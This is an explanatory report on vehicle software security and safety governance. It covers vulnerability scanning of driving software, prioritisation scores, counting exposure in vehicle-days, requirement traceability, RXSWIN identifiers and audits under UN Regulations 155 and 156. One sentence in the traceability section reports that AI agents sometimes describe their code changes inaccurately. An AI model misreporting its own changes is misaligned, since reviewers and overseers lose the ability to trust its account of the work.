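Only the first causes a warning, although it has the lowest score and dates from 2010. The warning calls for investigation but doesn't show that the image is vulnerable.

Names cause many of the false matches. At least two suppliers have a product called flex, so developers have to tell the checker which one they use. CVE-2016-10642 concerns a JavaScript package that installs the build tool cmake, but a search by name also matches it to cmake itself. A wrong name can also hide real flaws without any warning, as can omitting a static library from the SBOM.

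A "Patched" status does not guarantee that the flaw is fixed. When developers repair a flaw with a patch file, they write the CVE number in the file's header. The checker marks the flaw as "Patched" when it reads that number, without testing whether the patch works. For a flaw that could affect steering or braking, the manufacturer should also run a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one.

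The Linux kernel produces the most work, because the number of kernel CVEs has risen sharply since its developers began issuing their own. Yocto has a separate script that checks each flaw against the list of source files in the kernel build. For instance, it ignores CVE-2025-38384 if the build left out the flash-memory driver that contains the flaw. The Yocto Project says this cuts false positives by 70 to 80 per cent. This filtering is fairly safe, since an attacker can't exploit code that isn't in the car, but it is much harder to show that code in the car can never run.

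Two Honda engineers, Akiyama and Ninjouji (2026), presented a design for the cases that such rules can't settle. Simple rules and a small language model filter the easy matches, a stronger model suggests answers for the rest, and people make the final decision. The system freezes its inputs at the start so that engineers can later reconstruct the information it had. Akiyama and Ninjouji argue that without this step, nobody could explain why the system missed a flaw or blocked a release by mistake. A carmaker would still need to test the first filter on flaws with known answers, because people never see the matches it wrongly discards.

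### Severity, likelihood and physical harm

Even after this filtering, a carmaker usually has more flaws than it can repair at once. Three public measures help it choose:

| Measure | What it tells the carmaker | Form |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | How easily someone could exploit the flaw, and how badly this would affect the data and operation of a computer system | A score from 0 to 10 |
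| EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) | How likely it is that someone will try to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days | A probability, updated daily |
| KEV (Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue) | Whether CISA has evidence that someone has already exploited it | On the list or not |

A flaw's severity often doesn't match its likelihood of being exploited. In the scan of Apollo by Haque and colleagues, a critical flaw in the library loader-utils had an EPSS value of 15.8 per cent, while a flaw in json5 with the lower rating of high severity had a value of 40.5 per cent. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, describes four flaws that CISA added to its catalogue on 20 November. Three had a CVSS score of 9.8, and the fourth, in an SAP business program, had a score of 6.5. A company that repaired only flaws scoring 7 or more would have left the SAP flaw unrepaired while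 attackers were already exploiting it.

None of these measures shows how likely anyone is to get hurt. A flaw that lets an attacker crash a car's music player can have the same CVSS score as an equally easy-to-exploit flaw that lets an attacker crash the program that detects pedestrians, because each makes one program unavailable. CVSS 4.0 lets the company using the software record a danger to human safety, but published base scores leave it out. Haque and colleagues also warn that CVSS does not capture the effect on the whole vehicle.

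EPSS and the KEV catalogue mostly reflect attacks on office computers and websites. The ejs library in Apollo, which fills in templates for web pages, has an EPSS value of 93.5 per cent. This is the estimated probability that someone, somewhere, will attack a system that uses ejs, not the probability of an attack on a car. Conversely, a flaw in a rare braking controller may have a tiny EPSS value because few attackers have seen the controller.

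CISA no longer relies on one measure to decide which flaws federal agencies must repair first. Its June 2026 order, BOD 26-04, requires agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them postpone others (CISA, 2026). FedRAMP (2026) summarises the four factors the order uses: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst cases, agencies have three days to repair the flaw.

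The order does not apply to carmakers, but they could adapt its questions and add one about what the vehicle might do. The answer should come from the hazard analysis the manufacturer already has for its safety case. By that standard, a moderate flaw that can blind a robotaxi's cameras at 100 km/h is more urgent than a critical flaw in its seat-back screen, provided the screen can't send messages to the driving computer.

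### What a scan of three driving systems found

The study of Apollo, Autoware and openpilot by Haque and colleagues is one of the few public scans of complete driving software. They used Flawfinder to search C and C++ code for risky patterns, Bandit to do the same for Python, and Semgrep for both the code and its libraries. They also made SBOMs with a Microsoft tool and compared them with vulnerability records using a scanner called Grype. Semgrep gave these results:

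| | Apollo | Autoware Core | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in the project's own code | 71 | 7 | 57 |
| Findings in libraries | 91 | 0 | 1 |
| Libraries scanned | 1,515 | 0 | 314 |

As the last row shows, Semgrep found no vulnerable libraries in Autoware Core because it scanned none. Haque and colleagues suggest that the project may have a smaller or more contained codebase, but this result can't support that. Autoware depends heavily on ROS 2 packages, and Semgrep may not have recognised how the project lists them.

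The three repositories also have different purposes. Apollo is a nearly complete system that includes simulation and a web interface, Autoware Core is only part of Autoware, and openpilot only assists a driver. Apollo's larger total therefore doesn't show that its developers are more careless. Per 100 libraries scanned, Apollo had about 6 library findings and openpilot had 0.3, but even this comparison is unreliable because many of Apollo's libraries are JavaScript packages for web pages, which security researchers study heavily.

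A code finding is a warning that a pattern might be dangerous. The most common one, with 34 of the 135 code findings, was code that passes text to the operating system as a command. This is a serious flaw if an outsider can influence the text, but harmless if a developer's script always runs the same command. Haque and colleagues acknowledge that the tools produce false positives, and they could have estimated how many by checking a random sample. For example, if engineers had checked 30 of Apollo's 71 code findings at random and confirmed 6 as real flaws, they could have estimated that about 14 of the 71 were real.

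One of the study's tables lists 1,179 vulnerable Python files in openpilot, although Bandit analysed only 481 files. The table also gives 1,179 as the total number of weaknesses in that code. The two figures also match for Apollo's Python code (121) and Autoware's (9), but they differ for C and C++. The vulnerable-file counts for Python are therefore most likely counts of warnings.

Most of openpilot's 1,179 warnings concern the handling of exceptional conditions. Bandit's warnings in this category include one for every "assert" statement, and programmers routinely write them in tests. Haque and colleagues interpret the large number as a sign of frequent insecure code, but many of the warnings may come from openpilot's many tests. Their advice to update old libraries doesn't depend on this table and is still sensible.

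The study lists seven critical and high-severity library entries for Apollo as examples, but these describe only three different flaws, because json5 and loader-utils each appear in three versions. The two scanners also differ on severity, with Semgrep reporting 15 critical library findings in Apollo and Grype reporting 10. A carmaker that compares this year's total with last year's should use the same tool, settings and counting rules both times, because otherwise the total may change even if the software in its cars has not.

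### AI-found vulnerabilities and rising counts

By mid-November 2026, the year's CVE count was more than double the total of 48,150 for all of 2025. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November and that another service had counted 97,664 by the next morning. FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS and EPSS, had forecast 66,000 for 2026, and the count passed that in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

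A car whose software stayed the same all year could easily have had twice as many matches in November as in January, because flaws already in its code had since been published, where both the carmaker and potential attackers could read about them. A carmaker that scans more thoroughly than its competitors will also report more flaws, so a regulator that ranked companies by their number of matches would reward less thorough scanning.

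AI is not the only reason for the increase, because more organisations can now issue CVEs, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks. For this reason, the site does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited. VulnCheck does, and finds a stable share of about 1.4 per cent, or 1,363 exploited flaws so far in 2026. Because the total has doubled, a stable share means roughly twice as many exploited flaws. Google's researchers found a similar increase of almost 100 per cent, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

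Fixes have not kept pace with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a powerful AI model to search for flaws in important software, and Anthropic publishes a record of what it reports to open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in that record, only 217 of them labelled "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

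These numbers probably understate the project's usefulness. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the record covers only open-source software, so it leaves out vulnerabilities that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. But the reports create work for volunteers. The developers of curl, a data-transfer library that many cars contain, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

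Since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities only in public. More people can now help fix them, but attackers can also read about a flaw before a fix exists. Carmakers that use curl should watch these public reports rather than wait for a CVE. A flaw that is minor for most curl users may be more serious in a car that uses curl to download its maps.

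Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck's median time from a CVE's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, Cornelißen reports. This median excludes most flaws because it covers only those known to have been exploited. In July, about 1 per cent of the flaws found with AI were known to have been exploited. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher says that AI has so far helped people who look for flaws more than those who exploit them.

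Companies were struggling to keep up even before this wave. In 2024 they fully repaired 38 per cent of vulnerabilities, and in 2025 the share was smaller, according to a Verizon report cited by the security firm Tenable. These figures mostly concern office and web software. Carmakers publish hardly any comparable data, so it is unclear whether they have been patching faster or slower since AI tools became common.

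### Counting vehicle-days

A fleet operator can measure exposure time instead, which is how long each vehicle stays vulnerable to a flaw that affects it. The total for the fleet is the sum of (p − s) over all vehicles, where s is the day the exposure starts and p is the day that vehicle installs the patch. Suppose a flaw becomes public on day 0 and affects all 2,000 vehicles in a fleet:

| Vehicles | Day of installation | Vehicle-days of exposure | Share of the total |
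|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 | 33% |
| 800 | 20 | 16,000 | 44% |
| 200 | 40 | 8,000 | 22% |
| 2,000 | | 36,000 | |

The average vehicle was vulnerable for 18 days. The operator had patched 90 per cent of the fleet by day 20, but the other 200 vehicles account for 22 per cent of the total exposure. If an attack appears on day 30, only those 200 vehicles are still at risk, with 2,000 vehicle-days of exposure remaining.

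The operator can also use these numbers to decide where to focus its effort. Getting the last 200 vehicles to install the patch on day 20 would save 4,000 vehicle-days, as would releasing the patch two days earlier for everyone. If the flaw is in the map service, the operator might instead block suspicious archives on its own servers on day 2. As long as attackers have no other way to send an archive to the cars, this would cut the total to 4,000 vehicle-days and give engineers time to test the patch properly.

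The result depends heavily on the start date. If the supplier knew about the flaw 90 days before it became public, counting from that day adds 180,000 vehicle-days, five times the original total. This longer count is useful because it shows how quickly the supplier and carmaker dealt with what they knew. Counting from publication is also useful because it covers the time when any attacker could read about the flaw. An operator should state which start date it used and count the same way every year.

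Vehicles that are out of contact should count as vulnerable until they report the new version. Otherwise, an operator could improve its figures by losing track of its oldest cars. The operator can leave out vehicles for which it has a well-supported "not affected" statement, because the flaw can't harm them. It should also report exposure separately for flaws that could affect driving, because in a single total, many quick repairs to music players could hide one slow repair to the brakes. Laws may set deadlines for telling the authorities about a flaw, but meeting them doesn't shorten the exposure.

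### A slow response from a robot maker

Exposure can last much longer when a manufacturer doesn't respond to a report. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a Bluetooth flaw in the four-legged Go2 and B2 robots and the humanoid G1 and H1, all made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum, an attacker within radio range could take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby.

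Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May. They exchanged some messages but made little progress, and Unitree stopped replying in July. The two published the flaw on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon.

Even if the first message arrived on the last day of May, Unitree had 16 weeks to act before publication. For an owner with 100 robots, that is 11,200 robot-days in which the manufacturer knew of the flaw and the owner probably did not. The nine days between publication and the announcement add another 900. The robots were still vulnerable after the announcement, because a fix doesn't protect a robot until it is installed.

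The quick announcement suggests that technical difficulty was not the main cause of the delay, although Unitree may have started work before September. Publishing the flaw put pressure on the company but also revealed it to attackers while owners had no patch. Makris and Finisterre's decision to publish seems reasonable after two months of silence. It at least let owners protect themselves by switching off Bluetooth and keeping the robots on an isolated network.

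The flaw was in Unitree's own software and had no public record, so matching an SBOM against CVE records would not have warned these owners before September. They would have learned more by asking before purchase how quickly Unitree had answered earlier reports and how long its patches had taken to reach customers.

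## Can each safety requirement be traced to the version on the road?

After a software update, the manufacturer's safety tests of the old version may not apply to the new one. Engineers use traceability to work out which tests to repeat and which cars run software that passed them. Traceability means recorded links from each hazard to the software that should prevent it, the tests of that software, and the cars that run it.

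### From a hazard to a particular car

Suppose a robotaxi might brake too late for a pedestrian at night. Its manufacturer could record this chain:

| Item | Example record |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-12: the car brakes too late for a pedestrian in the dark |
| Safety requirement | SR-112: at speeds up to 50 km/h, detect a pedestrian at least 40 metres away at night |
| Software items | Detector program 5.2 and model weights 31, each with its hash |
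| Test result | T-880: passed on 14 October with those two hashes |
| Release | 2026.10, which contains both files |
| Vehicle | Car 4471, which reported release 2026.10 on 3 November |

An engineer can read the chain from top to bottom to find which cars have tested protection against the hazard. If the chain stops at the requirement, either nobody has written the software or nobody has recorded it. If the chain stops at the software items, there is no test result.

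After a crash involving car 4471, investigators can read the chain from bottom to top, from the release the car was running to the tests behind it and the requirement those tests addressed. They may find that the detector missed a pedestrian at the required 40 metres, which is a software fault, or that it met the requirement but 40 metres was not far enough. *SoK* (2026), a survey of traceability research, similarly describes following bug reports back through the code to separate coding errors from unclear requirements. Reading upwards can also reveal code that no requirement calls for, such as a forgotten test function that can move the car.

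Engineers can also use the links before a change, when ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, requires them to assess its effects. Someone who wants to replace weights 31 can follow the links to SR-112 and T-880 and see that the test has to run again. This is still laborious. According to *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), nearly 65 per cent of practitioners find managing changes to requirements a significant challenge, and the usual requirements tools don't automatically create links to models in other engineering programs.

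A test report may name only the model of car, which makes it easy to lose the link between the test and the exact software tested. UNECE's *RE3* (2025) proposes that official test reports identify the specific software on the test vehicle.

### What a score of 95 per cent means

Traceability completeness is the percentage of required links that have been recorded. Suppose a manufacturer has 400 safety requirements and wants to link each one to a hazard, a software item and a test result. That makes 1,200 required links. If the manufacturer has recorded 1,140 of them, its traceability completeness is 95 per cent.

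The score does not show how many requirements have all three links. If the 60 gaps affect 60 different requirements, only 340 of the 400, or 85 per cent, are fully traced. If 20 requirements each lack all three links, 95 per cent are fully traced. The second case is not necessarily safer, because those 20 requirements might all concern braking software from the same supplier. A manufacturer should therefore publish both the score and the percentage of requirements that are fully traced, and list the gaps.

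The manufacturer also decides which links to require, so it can raise its score by requiring fewer. A hazard that nobody thought of has no required links, so it doesn't affect the score.

A recorded link can also be wrong. Niu, Pan and colleagues report in *TVR* (2025), a study of automotive requirements, that engineers sometimes link a requirement to an unrelated one by mistake. Suppose an auditor checks 100 of the 1,140 links at random and finds 4 wrong. The best estimate is about 46 wrong links in total, but with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from 13 to 113.

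Then the manufacturer releases new weights, and 150 of the links lead to test results for the old ones. These links still exist, so completeness remains at 95 per cent, but they don't support the new release until someone repeats the tests. If 4 per cent of the other links are wrong as well, the figures look like this:

| Links counted | Number | Share of the 1,200 required |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1,140 | 95% |
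| Recorded and correct | About 1,094 | 91% |
| Recorded, correct and up to date | About 950 | 79% |

A tool can find outdated links by storing a hash of the item at each end and marking the link for review when either hash changes. An engineer still has to decide whether the link is valid, but an old test result can't be used to support a new release without the mismatch being flagged. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes making the links part of the code so that the build can check them. A build check can catch a reference to a deleted requirement, but it can't verify that the code still meets the requirements it references.

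Links to releases seem to be especially neglected. In *Establishing Traceability between Release Notes & Software Artifacts*, Nath, Roy and Jahan (2025) found that 47 per cent of release artifacts in the GitHub projects they examined lacked trace links and 12 per cent contained broken ones. A carmaker with paid staff and dedicated tools should do better than these open-source projects, but it can't assume so without measuring its own links.

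### Whether better links mean better software

The main evidence that components with more complete links tend to have fewer defects comes from *Preventing Defects* (2017). For each component in 24 medium-sized and large open-source projects, Patrick Rempel and Patrick Mäder measured how well the existing links supported particular development activities and compared this with the defect rate.

This correlation does not show that adding links prevents defects. How careful or rushed developers are may affect both how many links they record and how good their code is. Teams that record links diligently may also report more of their bugs, which could hide part of any benefit.

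Mäder and Alexander Egyed had already tested cause and effect more directly in a 2012 experiment. They gave 52 people maintenance tasks on programs that others had written, and provided trace links for half of the tasks. With the links, people worked 21 per cent faster on average and produced 60 per cent more correct solutions. This is good evidence that links help people change software, but weaker evidence for projects with many outdated links, which can lead developers to the wrong code.

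Neither study shows how many crashes a carmaker would avoid by raising its traceability completeness from 95 to 99 per cent. They measured defects and correct solutions, not injuries. A driving system can also fail because of poor training data or a missing requirement.

Legal duties don't guarantee good records either. *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) evaluated the traceability information in 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medical devices. It found nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to evaluate safety in good time. The sample is too small and too old to estimate how common such problems are today, and weak records don't prove that the devices were unsafe. But carmakers will probably face similar difficulties, because people who did not build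 the product must also be able to understand their records.

### Recovering missing links with language models

Filling gaps by hand is slow, so researchers have tried large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers usually report recall, the share of true links that the method finds, and precision, the share of its suggested links that are true.

Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, tested GPT-5 on three projects. One was Dronology, a research system for controlling drones, with 57 requirements and 184 code files. Of the 10,488 possible pairs of requirement and file, 393 are true links according to the project's reference list.

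| Method, on Dronology | Links suggested | Correct | True links missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 judges only the 20 files whose text is most similar to the requirement | 206 | 95 | 298 |
| GPT-5 reads all the code, with instructions to prefer false links to missed ones | 1,499 | 274 | 119 |
| One copy of GPT-5 argues for each link, another argues against, and a third decides | 752 | 198 | 195 |

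The first method does badly partly because requirements and code often use different words. Its search step discarded 217 of the 393 true links before GPT-5 could judge them. Across all three projects, the first method averaged 42.3 per cent recall and 43.6 per cent precision, the second averaged 80.9 per cent recall and 17.8 per cent precision, and the debate averaged 71.0 per cent recall and 24.5 per cent precision.

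At two minutes per link, an engineer would need about 50 hours to check the 1,499 suggestions for Dronology, compared with 350 hours to check every possible pair. The engineer would still miss 119 links and would not know which. A manufacturer that accepted all the suggestions without checking them would improve its completeness score, but four out of five of the new links would be wrong. Auditors should therefore ask how a manufacturer created its links as well as how many it has.

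Other studies report similar results. *TraceLLM* (2026) reports recall of roughly 60 to 70 per cent and concludes that people still have to supervise the process. In *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability* (2025), precision was high but recall ranged from 47 to 75 per cent, and some links led to code that was not among the files provided. A simple check that each file exists would remove these links. These tests used older models, and even GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so current models may well do better. Images are another difficulty, as most links in the industrial requirements studied in *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings* (2026) involved them.

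Checking existing links appears to be easier. Niu and colleagues gave language models each pair of requirements along with similar pairs that people had already labelled as correctly or incorrectly linked. The best accuracy on 2,132 pairs from an automotive system was 98.87 per cent, or about 24 mistakes. Accuracy fell only to 97.13 per cent with unfamiliar wording. The method also proposed 502 missing links, of which 85.5 per cent were correct and about 73 were wrong.

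These results are much better than those for Dronology, but the task was narrower. All the requirements concerned the fault codes that a garage reads from a car, and they followed just four patterns. A requirement about how a car should behave near a school would be harder to trace. Still, the study's industrial partner spends several weeks a year checking such links by hand, so even a tool limited to fault codes could be worthwhile.

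The amount of untraced code may grow as AI writes more software. Banerjee and colleagues note that AI-generated code typically lacks explicit links to requirements, and that AI agents sometimes describe their changes inaccurately. Having the agent name the requirement with each change and a reviewer confirm it would be more reliable than reconstructing the link a year later.

### Weights, maps and settings that change separately

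A robotaxi's parts often change on different schedules. The manufacturer might release new code every month, retrain the detector every quarter and correct maps daily. If four versions of the code, three sets of weights, five maps and two settings files are in use, there are 120 possible combinations, and the manufacturer may have tested only six.

Every file in an untested combination can have a valid signature and an approved hash. Suppose code 5.2 treats object type 4 as a traffic sign, but weights 32 use type 4 for cyclists. Each file works correctly with the version of the other that its developers had in mind, but together they make the car treat cyclists as traffic signs.

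The configuration baseline prevents this because it is a complete, approved set of versions. The manufacturer can list each version's name and hash in one signed file and compare that file with the list each car reports. For calibration values, the file gives the permitted range instead of a hash.

According to a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, regulated safety systems don't learn gradually on the road. Retraining creates a new version, which engineers have to validate before releasing it as a controlled update. If maps were corrected daily, repeating the full set of road tests for each one would be impractical. Instead, the manufacturer could approve an automatic checking program and the kinds of map correction it may accept, then record which map each car has. Adding a speed limit might need only the automatic checks, while a new type of junction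 would still need driving tests.

A fleet can also drift from its approved baselines. An update may fail on one ECU, or a garage may fit a replacement with older software. An engineer may change a setting on 30 cars to investigate a fault and forget to restore it. In a warehouse, a site manager may raise the robots' speed limit during a busy week.

Separate figures for each part can hide how many cars differ from the approved baseline. Suppose that, in a fleet of 5,000 cars, 99 per cent have the approved code, 98 per cent the approved weights, 97 per cent the approved map and 99.5 per cent the approved settings. The number of cars outside the baseline could be anywhere from 150, if the deviations overlap as much as possible, to 325, if no car has more than one. To find the true figure, the manufacturer has to check all four parts together on each car against the baseline.

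During a rollout, the manufacturer will normally have to accept two or more baselines at once, and it should set an end date for each old one. If a car's software matches none of them, the manufacturer can't use the baseline tests to argue that the car is safe, though the car isn't necessarily unsafe. Remote attestation makes the comparison between a car's software and the baselines more reliable than ordinary version reports do.

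### What an RXSWIN identifies

A manufacturer's own baseline does not show whether the authorities have approved the software. In many countries, a new model needs type approval, in which an authority confirms that the model meets UN regulations, each covering a subject such as brakes or steering. An RXSWIN links a vehicle's software to one of these approvals. The X stands for the regulation number, so the identifier for steering, covered by Regulation 79, is R79SWIN.

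The manufacturer chooses each RXSWIN, which covers all the software that affects the characteristics approved under a given regulation. That software may be spread over several ECUs, and one ECU may contribute to more than one RXSWIN, for example if it helps with both steering and braking. Under *UN Regulation No. 156*, the manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions and integrity data behind each RXSWIN.

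An RXSWIN has to change when a change to the relevant software leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. Smaller changes can leave it as it is. It therefore behaves differently from a version number or a hash:

| Change to the steering software | Version number | Hash | R79SWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers correct a message in a log file | Normally changes | Changes | Can stay the same |
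| Developers alter the steering limits, which requires an extension of the approval | Normally changes | Changes | Must change |
| An attacker alters the file | Stays the same unless the attacker edits it | Changes | Stays the same unless the attacker edits it |

Two cars with the same R79SWIN can therefore legally run different steering software. An inspector can read the identifier through the diagnostic port to learn which approval should cover the software. The inspector also needs the register to find out which versions that approval allows, and the hashes to check that nobody has altered the software. The regulation also requires manufacturers to document how they protect the identifiers stored in a vehicle against unauthorised changes.

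In its original form, Regulation 156 lets manufacturers do without RXSWINs if they declare the software versions to the approval authority and update the declaration whenever a version changes. A new set of amendments, the 01 series, makes RXSWINs mandatory, according to the terms of reference of UNECE's task force on the subject. Some vehicles may still not store them. On 20 November 2026, Japan proposed that manufacturers of these vehicles provide a link from the software versions that an inspector can read to the matching RXSWIN. This would be useful because a list of version numbers alone doesn't show which approval applies.

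### The dispute over other UN regulations

Regulation 156 covers software updates in general, while the rules for steering and brakes are in separate regulations. In November 2025, UNECE's World Forum unanimously adopted common provisions on RXSWINs that all these regulations can refer to. UNECE's *Proposal to amend Annex 7 with regard to software identification numbers (RxSWIN)* records that France then urged the working groups to add the references as soon as they could.

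UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026), submitted to the working group on automated vehicles, would require manufacturers to tell test laboratories which hardware and software influence a system's performance. It originally covered 13 regulations, including those on brakes, steering and automated lane keeping. Supporters hope it will let manufacturers obtain separate approvals for software on cars already in use and on new cars, for instance when the factory switches to a different sensor. Manufacturers could also extend an approval for an update after production has ended, which matters for cars that stay on the road for 20 years.

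UNECE's *UN R156* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OICA, the international association of carmakers, doubted that the additions would achieve much and warned of a circular reference, in which Regulation 156 and the other regulations rely on each other. UNECE's *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 51, 64, 138, 141, 142* (2026) reports that in September OICA told the working group on noise and tyres that more than 100 regulations would need amending. OICA doubted that UNECE could repeat its recent effort to adapt its regulations to automated driving. France replied that every working group had a mandate to do this.

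The carmakers have not rejected the idea completely. OICA and CLEPA, which represents suppliers, proposed extending the RXSWIN provisions to earlier versions of several regulations. UNECE's *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27* shows that the two associations also wanted to drop a requirement that vehicles approved under the regulations on automated lane keeping and driver assistance comply with the new version of Regulation 156. Dropping it would remove part of the circularity they object to, which the World Forum has already reduced by placing the common definition in a separate resolution.

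According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan asked whether manufacturers may make updates that affect an approval if the relevant regulation does not refer to the common provisions. The question suggests that these references could have a practical effect. Japan also asked whether authorities other than the one that granted the approval should have access to the manufacturer's register. Without access, an inspector in another country could read an R79SWIN but not look up what it stands for.

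The argument for adding the references is strongest for rules on steering, braking and automated driving, where an update can directly change how a car moves. OICA's concern about the workload is more convincing for rules on tyre equipment or reversing alarms. UNECE could start with the first group and amend the others when it next revises them, although mixing old and new rules would make Japan's question more urgent.

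On 3 September the task force agreed on some of the details. It still needed new wording on how the proposal applies to the regulations on cybersecurity and automated lane keeping, and the Netherlands was concerned about discontinued vehicles and multiple approvals, according to UNECE's *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). The group on noise and tyres met the same week and postponed its discussion to its next session. Later that month, the working group on automated vehicles asked to see the amendments to its own proposal again at its next session, as an official document.

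## What does an audit of software updates show?

Manufacturers write most of the records that link software to its tests and approvals, so someone else has to check that these records are complete and true. In the EU and other places that apply the UN vehicle rules, approval authorities do this by auditing the manufacturer. An authority can also appoint another organisation, called a technical service, to carry out tests and inspections for it.

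### Two regulations and two certificates

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system, meaning processes for finding, treating and monitoring the risk of attacks. The system must include risks from suppliers and cover a model from its development until the last vehicle is off the road. Manufacturers must deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe", but the regulation gives no number of days. If a fleet waited 40 days for a patch, an auditor has to judge whether that was reasonable for the flaw in question.

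UN Regulation 156 requires a software update management system (SUMS), the processes for preparing, delivering and recording updates. Its scope differs slightly from that of Regulation 155. Regulation 156 covers farm tractors that accept updates, which Regulation 155 does not, and neither covers drones or warehouse robots.

Under both regulations, the authority first audits the manufacturer's processes and issues a certificate. The manufacturer needs this certificate to get type approval for a model, which involves a second check that includes testing a vehicle. The regulations differ in what happens after that.

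| | Regulation 155 | Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest validity of the certificate | Three years | Three years |
| Regular reports from the manufacturer | At least once a year, on attacks and on whether protections still work | None |
| If the company no longer meets the requirements | The authority must withdraw the certificate | The authority may withdraw the certificate |
| If the certificate expires | The authority reviews the approvals of affected models and may withdraw them | Existing approvals stay valid |

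A lapsed certificate is therefore a bigger threat to a manufacturer under Regulation 155 than under Regulation 156, where it mainly prevents the company from getting new approvals.

Three standards from ISO, the international standards body, help companies prepare. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering for road vehicles, and the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) writes that the standard maps closely to Regulation 155. ISO 24089 covers software update engineering and is the closest match to Regulation 156, according to VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. ISO/PAS 5112 is a guide for auditors of a company's cybersecurity engineering.

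Neither audit assesses whether the driving software drives well enough. The UN's 2026 rules on automated driving systems add a separate audit of safety management.

### What the manufacturer has to record

*UN Regulation No. 156* lists the documents a manufacturer must keep for each update and the functions a vehicle must have. The table arranges them by when they apply.

| Stage | What the manufacturer must document or demonstrate |
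|---|---|
| Before | The purpose of the update and the systems it may affect |
| Before | Whether it affects an approved system, and whether the company asked an authority to approve it |
| Before | The target vehicles, and confirmation that their last known configuration is compatible |
| Before | Confirmation that the update passed its tests |
| During | How and under what conditions the update may run, and that it will run safely and securely |
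| During | For over-the-air updates, that the vehicle has enough power and can recover or reach a safe state if the update fails |
| During | That nobody can drive the vehicle if driving would be unsafe, and that a skilled person is present if a step such as recalibrating a sensor requires one |
| After | The new configuration of approved systems, including hardware, software versions and parameters |
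| After | An updated register of the software versions and hashes or checksums behind each RXSWIN, the identifier that ties software to an approval |
| After | For over-the-air updates, how the user can learn whether the update succeeded and what it changed |

The required documents include a list of the vehicles the company meant to update, but not a list of those that installed the update. The company needs installation data anyway, because it has to check each vehicle's last known configuration before sending the next update, so an auditor can reasonably ask for that data.

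Manufacturers must keep the material they showed at approval until at least ten years after they stop producing the model. If the last car of a model leaves the factory in 2030 and stays in use for 20 years, the manufacturer may delete this material in 2040, ten years before the car is scrapped.

### What the certificate covers

The SUMS certificate shows that an authority was satisfied with the manufacturer's processes when it checked them. It lists the manufacturer's name and address, the authority, the audit report number and an expiry date, but not models, software versions or findings. The authority can check again at any time, and the manufacturer must report changes that affect the certificate.

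In November 2025, the World Forum, the UN body that adopts these regulations, approved the 01 series of amendments to Regulation 156 by 42 votes to none, according to UNECE. The amendments make RXSWINs mandatory for updates to registered vehicles and require certificates to name the series they cover. UNECE says a company may have to change its management system to meet the new requirements. Someone checking a certificate should therefore look at the series as well as the expiry date, because a certificate for the original version doesn't show that the company is ready for mandatory RXSWINs.

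Authorities also have an interpretation document to help them assess companies consistently. In April 2026, the UN task force on software updates proposed a new version for the 01 series. It describes how manufacturers can show compliance through documents, presentations and an audit, and refers to ISO 24089 for support. UNECE notes that this guidance is not mandatory.

### An audit from start to finish

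Suppose a carmaker has sent out 300 software releases in three years from three engineering sites. The auditor and the company first agree on the audit's scope, which is the sites, models, suppliers and years it will cover. If they leave out the site that handles emergency releases, the audit will have no findings about those releases, even if the site handles them badly.

The auditor then needs a complete list of releases to sample from. The release team could leave an embarrassing release off a list it wrote itself. The log of signing operations is a better source if a different team controls it, because every release needs a signature.

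For each release in the sample, the auditor follows the records from the change request to the vehicles. The auditor checks that the hash in the test report matches the one in the signing log, that the manufacturer listed the target vehicles, and that it assessed the effect on approvals before the release date. Releases that the manufacturer decided not to report to the authority deserve particular attention, because if it wrongly concludes that an update doesn't affect an approval, the authority may never hear of the update. Under Regulation 156, authorities check such decisions periodically and may do so by sampling.

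Interviews show whether people follow the written procedures. VCA assesses the documents and also interviews people involved in the processes, which it describes as a very different approach from conventional vehicle regulations. An auditor might ask three engineers to name the person who can approve an urgent fix on a Sunday night. If they give three different names, the company probably doesn't follow its procedure, even if the procedure is well written.

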